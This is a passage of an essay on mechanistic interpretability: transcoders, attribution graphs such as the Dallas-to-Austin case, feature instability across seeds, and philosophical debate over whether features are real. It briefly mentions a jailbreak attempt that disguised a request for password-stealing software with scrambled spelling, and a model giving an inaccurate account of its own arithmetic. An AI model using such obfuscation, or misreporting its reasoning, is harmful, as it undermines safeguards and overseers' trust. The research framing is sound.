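The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ is the penalty for each active element. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the bias is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3.1, 3.9) is exactly 3.1 times the first direction plus 3.9 times the second. It is also roughly 5 times the third, which gives (3, 4) and a squared error of 0.02. If λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for the exact reconstruction and 0.12 for the approximate one, so the approximate one is preferred. If λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.02 and 0.03, and the exact one is preferred. The researcher's choice of λ therefore partly determines which elements are active.

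A count changes in jumps, which makes it awkward to train on, so researchers use a smooth substitute. In a closely related method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, pass each element's strength through a function that rises from zero and levels off at one, then add up the results to get something close to a count.

Nothing in this training refers to meaning. Researchers have found empirically that many of the resulting elements are active on texts with something recognisable in common, and this is the main reason people use the method.

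### Replacing part of the network

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but doesn't explain how the network computes the next activations from them. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an autoencoder's features typically combine very many neurons, each with its own non-linear response. The effect of one feature on a later one then depends on what else is active, and tracing it can produce an unmanageably large circuit.

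A transcoder gets around this by imitating an MLP layer instead of rewriting its activations. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output, using sparse elements in between. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, use a "cross-layer" version in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If *a*ₖ is the list of feature activations at layer *k*, the predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

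*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃,

where the columns of the matrix *D*ₖ₃ are the vectors that the features of layer *k* add at layer 3.

Cross-layer transcoders make explanations shorter. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step path in which Copenhagen features only activated further Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features at the first layer. But the longer explanation also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the shorter one hides this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original network works like the longer explanation, the shorter one is unfaithful to it.

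Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder, while leaving attention unchanged, gives a replacement model. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, so its outputs often differ from the original model's. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, subtract each predicted MLP output from the real one, and add the difference back as an error term. If the real output is (1.0, 0.5) and the transcoder predicts (0.8, 0.6), the error term is (0.2, −0.1). They also freeze some scaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each other position, at their values from the original run.

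The error terms make the local replacement model reproduce the original's output exactly. They would do so however bad the transcoder was, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near a point, which may match the curve perfectly at that point but diverge from it further away.

### Attribution graphs and labels

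An attribution graph is a diagram of what happens in the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of *s* and *w*(*s*→*t*) measures how far what *s* writes lines up with what *t* reads, once the frozen attention has moved it around. With made-up numbers, a feature with activation 3 and a weight of 0.4 to another feature contributes 1.2 to it. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, and if that exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature is active. It is this simple addition that the freezing buys.

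Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A few hundred nodes may remain, and someone has to interpret them.

To label a feature, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active, the output tokens it promotes, and the features it connects to. Features near the input are often easy to label because they respond to a particular word. Many features near the output are also easy because they promote a particular word, and they get labels like "say Austin". Features in between are harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels proposed by a language model but found human labels more reliable.

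Human labels can also be wrong. Arithmetic is a good test of them because researchers can check exactly when a feature responds across every sum of two numbers below 100. The researchers at first thought, from example texts alone, that one feature represented any sum ending in 5. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They suspect that their labels are considerably less accurate for subjects like refusals, where no such check is available.

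Finally, the researchers group features by hand into "supernodes". When the model had to continue "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts and spellings. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none covered all the cases they needed.

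### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known application is in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin" with a probability of 98%. A person would probably reason in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised an association between the words.

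The researchers sorted the features they found into several groups. The "capital" group included four features that respond most strongly to that exact word and one that responds to words for "capital" in several languages. The "Texas" group contained features for various contexts related to the state, none of them specific to a city. The "say a capital" group promoted the names of capitals. The output tokens that one of its features promotes most strongly seem unrelated, but the researchers included it because it is often active just before the name of a country's capital. The "say Austin" group included a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas, which the researchers classified by the word it promotes rather than by what it responds to.

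In the graph, the "Dallas" features, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activate the "Texas" group, while "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" promote the answer both directly and through "say Austin". An arrow also runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which gives the graph a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tests whether this account of the replacement model also holds for the original network by setting each group of features in the original to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Setting the "Dallas" group to minus two times its normal activation reduced the "Texas" and "say Austin" features to zero, while no other group fell below 88% of its usual activation. The model's most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), so it still named a state capital, but not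 the capital of Texas. Suppressing the "capital" group made "Texas" the most likely answer, which would have been correct if the prompt had asked only for the state.

In the more impressive test, the researchers swapped the state. They ran similar prompts about other places, such as "the state containing Oakland", and collected the features that took the place of "Texas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and added the features they had collected.

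| Features added in place of "Texas" | Strength | Likeliest answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These results answer the kind of what-if question that Woodward expects an explanation to answer. If the "Texas" features merely accompanied the answer, or if the model relied only on the shortcut from "Dallas", there would be no reason to expect the model to answer "Atlanta" when someone put in the Georgia features. The team also fixed its labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to attribute the success to flexible labelling.

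Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is less informative, because the way the researchers intervene guarantees that certain direct effects on other features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the output. The interventions are also stronger than anything the network would normally undergo. The features that needed eightfold strength all came from places that are not US states, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these may fit less naturally into the mechanism. So the experiments support the claim that the network has an intermediate step for the state, but they don't show how much its ordinary answer depends on that step and how much on the shortcut.

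### How much the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The errors in the replacement model are easier to measure. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features, built for a smaller research model with 18 layers, had an error of about 11.5% with 88 features active. When Ameisen and colleagues ran this second transcoder as a full replacement model, without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. To exclude easy cases, they tested only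 tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

In the local replacement model, some of the influence on the output traces back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest begins at error terms. On one sample prompt, 61% of the influence traced back to the words, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders of the same total size. An error term has no inputs in the graph, so whatever led up to it remains unexplained. In one example, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

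Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure. When the model was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the right option, but did not show how the model had identified that option as right, because that step took place in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this made their graphs "essentially useless". The graphs also leave out features that are inactive because others have suppressed them, though explaining some hallucinations requires explaining why a "can't answer" feature is inactive.

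Even where the graph is fairly complete, it may describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs did better at a coarser level, where one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

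### The same features in different explanations

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is the clearest case of reuse. It was first found in the graph for 36 + 59, where the model appears to work out in parallel that the sum is near 92 and that it ends in 5, then combine the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from 6 and 6, so the paper cautions against reading too much into the exact numbers.

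Lindsey and colleagues then looked for other texts on which this feature was active. One was a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, in which the model predicted that an observation starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and the model predicted 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The graph for the citation also contained several other features from the graphs for plain sums, along with features related to the journal's founding date.

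This somewhat resembles the beam-splitter matrix, which physicists use for both mirrors and superconducting circuits. But physicists choose to apply the matrix to each device, whereas researchers found the addition feature already active on citations in the same network, and could check by intervening that it made a difference. It is harder to establish how far such findings carry over to new tasks and data, which needs separate tests.

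The same feature can also play different roles in different explanations. Given "(4 + 5) \* 3", the model has features for 4 + 5 that push it towards outputting "9". Other features represent the multiplication still to be done, and when these are active, the same "4 + 5" features feed into the calculation of 27.

In other cases it is less clear what recurs. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language, although this required about six times the synonym features' normal activation. As a group, the features evidently have much the same function in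 each language, even if individual features differ in importance.

Sometimes no single feature in a group is active on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specialised as the transcoder got larger. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example is about law and government in Texas, which has no particular bearing on the question. So boxes with the same label in two diagrams may hold different features, and what the explanations share may be a category that the researchers supplied. This doesn't make the explanations wrong, since the interventions work on whole groups, but counting labels isn't enough to measure how economical they are.

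### What the researchers take a feature to be

Ameisen and colleagues describe features as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations", but in practice they mean the units of their transcoder. These units do not quite fit Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition of a feature as a direction in activation space, because a cross-layer unit reads along one direction and writes along a separate one in each layer it writes to.

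Lindsey and colleagues are more guarded. They compare features to the cells of an organism, but add that cells are well defined, whereas their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and changes with their tools. They treat the idea that features are the basic units of computation as a hypothesis. They expect that cross-layer transcoders are not the best long-term way to describe models, and call their method a stepping stone. They make firmer claims about mechanisms, such as the intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, but present these only as proof that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They can do all of this without deciding whether a good explanation needs features to be real parts of the network.

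### Methods in use in 2026

Other groups have since used the same construction. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, now including researchers from Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode as well as Anthropic, replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. According to Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts interpretability tools, four of the teams involved shared the work of comparing eleven kinds of transcoder. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. The method recovered interesting structure, but there were hints that the sparse model divides the computation differently from the network.

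Academic groups have reduced the resources the method needs and made it more general. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies per-layer transcoders to a model that handles images and text, and human experts derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar method to networks that generate images. Its features also get their meaning from the examples that activate them most, and the paper states that the graph is useful only if the features correspond to meaningful concepts rather than arbitrary directions.

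Researchers have made progress on two of the gaps that Anthropic's team identified in 2025. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that the research group OpenMOSS has added sparse, interpretable attention units to the replacement model. Its version of the Dallas graph, for a small open model, can show which pairs of features make one position attend to another. Labelling is also becoming automatic. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a procedure in which language models label the features and sort them into supernodes, and reports useful results on 15 reference graphs. Unlike human researchers, the procedure does not take into account where a feature occurs in the network and the prompt, or how features influence each other.

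OpenAI has instead tried training a network with very few non-zero weights from the start. Lin and colleagues describe a tool for exploring one such network, trained on Python code, in which the labels apply to the network's own neurons and channels. This avoids the risk of a mismatched replacement model, but only for networks trained this way. They also describe a benchmark with some 16,000 artificial features. Because its designers put the features in, they can check whether a sparse autoencoder finds the right ones, which nobody can do for an ordinary language model.

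Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, its *Circuits Updates* presented a version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. The May update had reported preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behaviour. This suggests that a label based only on the texts that activate a feature leaves out something important.

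The most ambitious recent method does not use a learned dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, describes the Jacobian lens. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the residual stream that most increases the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Each direction is labelled with its token, so nobody has to guess a label from examples, but the basic method covers only concepts that fit into a single token.

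The researchers used these directions to repeat the logic of the Dallas experiment on a larger scale. When they gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To test whether the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained a trace of "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers, as expected if the model uses the concept to compute the answer.

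To test reuse directly, the researchers also replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for each question. The model's answers about the capital, language and continent changed to those for China. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

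These directions never account for more than 10% of the variation in the network's activations, and the paper treats them as a minority of the model's features. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The paper suggests that the model may do its arithmetic somewhere the lens does not pick up, or that it may represent small numbers in directions that don't line up with the words for them.

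## Whether features must correspond to parts of the network

Anthropic's researchers explained how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" while leaving open what a feature is. Bell complained that quantum mechanics textbooks never say what counts as a measurement, and a critic in his spirit would object that researchers never define a feature. This critic would consider the explanation incomplete until someone says what features are and which ones the network contains.

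Healey's account of quantum theory suggests a reply. Researchers can describe the prompt, the activations and the answer without mentioning features. They use features to work out what to expect, for example that the answer will change to "Atlanta" if they replace the "Texas" features with "Georgia" ones. If these expectations are reliable and show what the answer depends on, the features help explain the answer, whether or not they correspond to parts of the network. Both positions apply ideas about physics to a subject Bell and Healey did not have in mind.

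Realists about features hold that a network contains them whether or not anyone looks for them, while instrumentalists treat them as tools for predicting and controlling the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi lean towards realism, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) doubts the stronger view that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

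In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) note that some researchers hope to check claims such as "a model will never lie" by listing all of a model's features. An incomplete list would be little use for this, because lying might involve a feature missing from it. Predicting what happens when one state replaces another requires much less than a complete list.

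### Earlier comparisons with quantum theory

Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, seem to have come closest to this comparison, though they don't use Bell or Healey. They start from the work of the theorist Karen Barad, who built on Bohr's idea that what a physicist observes depends on the measuring apparatus. They think an explanation emerges from the network, the tools, the people using them and the context together, and they reject the assumption that it already lies inside the network.

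One of their examples is a group of features that Anthropic's researchers labelled "Michael Jordan". Some of these features respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Michael Jordan. This is a good reason to be wary of the label, but it gives less support to their more dramatic claim that the original model vanishes when researchers replace it with a simplified one. The original is still there, and researchers test their graphs by intervening in it. The Healey-like reply is more modest, since it accepts as plain fact what the activations are and how the output changes.

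*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) uses the mathematics of the uncertainty relation from quantum theory to study why tiny changes to an input can fool a network and why language models hallucinate. It calls the analogy purely mathematical and does not discuss what features are.

### What a readable network changes

The comparison fails in an important respect, because researchers can inspect all of a network's weights and activations and intervene on them repeatedly, and recording an activation does not disturb it. Physicists, by contrast, disagree about what an electron does between the source and the screen. Bell wanted a theory that left nothing to the physicist's discretion, and a neural network's arithmetic comes about as close to this as anything does.

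So the critic's complaint has to be about a higher-level term, since we know what exists in a network at the lowest level. Bell did not require every higher-level term to appear in the basic theory. Bohmian mechanics, for example, has no special law for pointers, but the positions of the particles determine where a pointer is. The equivalent question is whether the weights and activations determine which features a network has.

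A feature need not match any single neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared a random subset of features, from a dictionary of a million for Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, with the neurons in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features in this subset, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

In one sense, though, the critic's demand is very easy to meet. For any particular autoencoder, the strength of each feature is an exact function of the activations. A researcher can therefore define the "Texas" feature as a numbered element of a particular dictionary, and anyone with the dictionary can calculate whether it is active. Textbook quantum mechanics doesn't define measurement nearly as precisely. But another dictionary would define different features just as exactly, so the critic still needs a reason to prefer one dictionary to the others.

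The Healey-like reply is also harder to defend for a network, because its internals can be read. Healey declines to say which slit a molecule went through because he thinks the claim would have hardly any content. Descriptions of what happens in a network between the prompt and the answer don't have this problem. An instrumentalist about features therefore needs another argument, such as evidence that the network doesn't determine which features to choose.

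### One vector, two descriptions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and on some input each has an activation of 3. The vector (3, 3) is 3 units along each axis:

(3, 3) = 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1).

It is also about 4.24 units along the diagonal:

(3, 3) ≈ 4.24 × (0.707, 0.707).

Apart from rounding, both descriptions are complete. If the first axis stands for "blue" and the second for "square", one description lists two features and the other lists a single feature, "blue square". If inputs with blue squares were common, an autoencoder's sparsity penalty would tend to favour the single feature, regardless of how the network uses the vector.

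The weights can sometimes help. If one neuron in the next layer reads only the first number and another reads only the second, the network can respond to blueness and squareness separately, and the two-feature description fits what it does. If everything in later layers reads only the sum of the numbers, then (6, 0) and (3, 3) have the same effect, and only the position along the diagonal matters. In a real network, many later components read the same vector along different directions, so there may be no single best description.

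Physicists face a similar choice when they write a quantum state as a sum of other states. For large objects, decoherence usually makes one choice much more useful than the rest. Interpretability researchers would like to find something in a network that makes one choice of features much more useful than the others.

### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the sixth MLP layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. If the layer has one correct list of features and autoencoders find it, the two dictionaries should contain the same elements, though probably in a different order.

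Because the features can be in a different order in each dictionary, they used an algorithm that pairs each of the 32,768 features in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible on average. They did this once for the directions that the features read and once for the directions that the features write. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

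Some of the unmatched features were quite interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it identified the texts that activated the feature. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words.

The overlap rose with longer training and fell as the dictionaries grew. It was also higher for autoencoders that penalise the total strength of the active features than for those that allow only a fixed number of features to be active. Earlier work with smaller dictionaries, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had found training robust to the seed. A shared seed can also make agreement look more impressive than it is. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues had matched features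 across neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" concludes that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features a model truly uses. A realist could reply that there is a true list, and that each autoencoder's dictionary includes the most important features on it but differs from the others over the rest. Random sampling from the list would not explain the results, because larger dictionaries would then cover more of the list and overlap more, and they overlapped less.

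There is now some evidence for this. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. Across several models and kinds of autoencoder, the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial details of spelling or wording.

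Groups of the unstable features reflected the same low-dimensional subspaces in different runs, however, so they were not just noise. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). The vector (3, 1) is 3 units and 1 unit along the first pair, or about 2.83 and 1.41 units along the second. Two autoencoders could learn different pairs and still capture the same plane. This result fits a structuralist view, since the plane recurs even where the individual directions do not. Esfeld's question about what realises the structure is also easy to answer here, because the activations realise it.

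### Incomplete and divisible features

Even perfect agreement between autoencoders would not establish realism, because they all favour sparse descriptions and could all make the same mistakes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) investigated whether autoencoders agree by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features cannot be divided further). Most of their experiments used eight autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features each.

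To test completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. This improves the reconstruction if the added feature contains something new, but worsens it if the feature duplicates something, because the sum then counts the same thing twice. Many features were new. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature dictionary had nothing similar. On texts where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.589 higher than on other texts, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.293 higher.

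To test whether features can be broken down further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, treating each direction as if it were an activation vector. This autoencoder approximated each one as a combination of about four more basic directions from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein was broken down into directions for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of the more basic directions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original directions, so these concepts don't fully describe the Einstein feature.

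Leask and colleagues attribute such combinations to the sparsity penalty. With three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but each description uses two of them. With nine combined features, such as "blue square", each description uses only one, so the penalty favours the combined features once the dictionary is large enough to include them.

These results count more against the idea of a complete catalogue than against realism in general. A feature can be real even if it has smaller parts, as a cell does, and an incomplete dictionary may contain only real features. The bigger worry for a realist is that a dictionary may include "blue square" because this uses one fewer active element, even if the network never treats blue squares as a unit. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they are unsure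 whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

Williams and colleagues think researchers worry about a feature splitting into several finer ones mainly because they assume that a network has "One True Decomposition". Without this assumption, researchers can judge a coarse dictionary and a fine one by how well each supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Mechanisms at several levels can all be real, so this view is not quite instrumentalism. Some decompositions will serve these aims badly, so not every decomposition is acceptable.

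By that standard, autoencoders have a mixed record. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites many studies in which they did worse than methods trained on labelled examples when researchers already knew which concept to look for. It also reports Peng and colleagues' reply that autoencoders are good at discovering concepts nobody had specified in advance. An instrumentalist could be content with that. But the paper also criticizes researchers for having proposed standards such as atomicity without a principled account of what function features should serve.

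### Features in untrained networks

A label may describe a feature accurately even if the feature has nothing to do with what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they ran the trained models with a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent effect on the activations.

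A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then given passages with some words marked, and used each label to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. In the control, the labels worked little better than chance.

Even a random network gives each word a fairly consistent pattern of activations, which an autoencoder can pick out. Most features of the random networks responded to only one word or a few, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. So the labels for a random network may well be true, but they explain little because the network does nothing interesting.

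Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score for labels doesn't prove that the features of trained networks are meaningful. They do not claim that the features are meaningless, and they mention a study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. The result about label scores is awkward for a realist who relies on good labels. It is less awkward for the Healey-like reply, which requires an explanation to show what the output depends on, since a label alone does not show this.

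### When an activation represents something

Intervening on an activation can show that it affects the output, but labelling it "Texas" also makes a claim about what it represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the thing inside the network that carries the information, from its *content*, what the information is about. A direction in a dictionary is a precise vehicle, but it is much less clear what gives it the content "Texas" rather than, say, "places whose capital is Austin".

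Common definitions of "feature" don't settle whether features must correspond to parts of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, treats features as "manipulable internal objects associated with concepts of interest", but "associated" could cover many relations. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that in a well-known toy model, features are known directions in the input, while in autoencoders they are dictionary directions in activation space.

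Harding (2023) offers a more demanding standard in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Yetman (2025) observes in *Representation in large language models* that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody navigates by that information. The condition about misrepresentation is included because people also want to explain mistakes. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher explains the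 error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in the model can stand for "verb" when the word is in fact a noun.

Harding turns the conditions into experiments in which a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and then intervenes to remove, modify or correct the information. The "Texas" features meet these standards fairly well, since swapping them for California features makes the model answer much as if it had mistaken the state. A more convincing case of misrepresentation would be an error that the model makes without intervention and that researchers could fix by correcting the activation.

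Harding calls her conditions building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition. Yetman's own account leaves out misrepresentation. Its test is whether the information enables robust behaviour, successful or not. Someone who always reads the map of Toronto with north and south reversed will get lost in a consistent way, but is still using the map.

If a direction meets Harding's conditions, it seems wrong to call it merely a tool for forming expectations, since the network uses the information the direction carries. This supports a point like Menon's against Healey, that a term can guide inferences and also track something. But the conditions don't require features to be unique or atomic. Two dictionaries could contain different, overlapping directions that all meet them, so the conditions won't satisfy a critic who wants one correct list of features.

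### Decomposing the weights

Lee Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of decomposition as "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase that Williams and colleagues quote. Sharkey doubts that features are the joints. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, the blogger elsiejang1 reports his argument that the field treats "feature" as a fundamental term but cannot adequately define it, and that it took its concepts from computational neuroscience without checking whether they suit artificial networks. He proposes treating mechanisms as the basic unit instead.

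One way to pursue this is to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the matrix on the left below, where a semicolon separates the rows. It is the sum of two simpler ones:

( 2  1 ; 1  2 ) = ( 1.5  1.5 ; 1.5  1.5 ) + ( 0.5  −0.5 ; −0.5  0.5 ).

For the input (3, 3), the piece with all positive entries produces the layer's whole output, (9, 9), and the other piece produces (0, 0). For the input (3, −3), the positive piece produces (0, 0) and the other produces the whole output, (3, −3). If the layer received only inputs like these, it would be natural to say that it contained two mechanisms and used one at a time.

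A Bell-like critic should like this approach because the pieces have to add up to the network's actual weights. An autoencoder may pick up patterns that come from the text, as in the random networks, whereas these pieces are in a fairly literal sense parts of what does the computing. But the matrix doesn't determine how to split it. It is also the sum of ( 2  0 ; 0  2 ) and ( 0  1 ; 1  0 ), and for an input such as (3, 0) each split needs both of its pieces. The case for one split over another therefore depends on which inputs the network normally receives and on a preference for using few pieces at a time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) observes that a realist who wants to recover a network's true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Adding up to the right weights doesn't provide that evidence, since more than one split does so.

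## Whether a match between model and network can be too easy to find

Researchers can split a layer's weights in more than one way, which is a small example of a larger problem. If an explanation only has to match the structure of what it explains, its value depends on how hard such a match is to find. A match that researchers could have found between any model and any network provides almost no evidence about the network they are studying.

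### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that physics gives us knowledge only of the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. In his view, we know that the things in that world stand in relations with a certain pattern, but not what the things or the relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge.

A theory might claim that some relation arranges a teapot, a shoe and the moon in a chain, with the first related to the second and the second to the third. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so the set containing only (teapot, shoe) and (shoe, moon) is such a relation, and the theory is true. We can construct a relation this way for any pattern and any collection with enough members. The claim that *some* relation has the pattern therefore implies only that there are enough things.

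Telling real relations from ones made up for the purpose requires knowing more than structure, as Russell conceded. Someone who claims to know only structure therefore can't answer the objection by requiring the relation to be real.

The trick also works on networks. Suppose a network has two yes-or-no inputs, and each of the four combinations produces a different activation vector. Someone can define a "feature" by listing the vectors on which it is active. There are sixteen possible lists, including one for "both inputs are yes" and one for "exactly one input is yes". The network contains all sixteen features in this weak sense, regardless of what it later does with the vectors.

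### Why Ptolemy's model is hard to exclude

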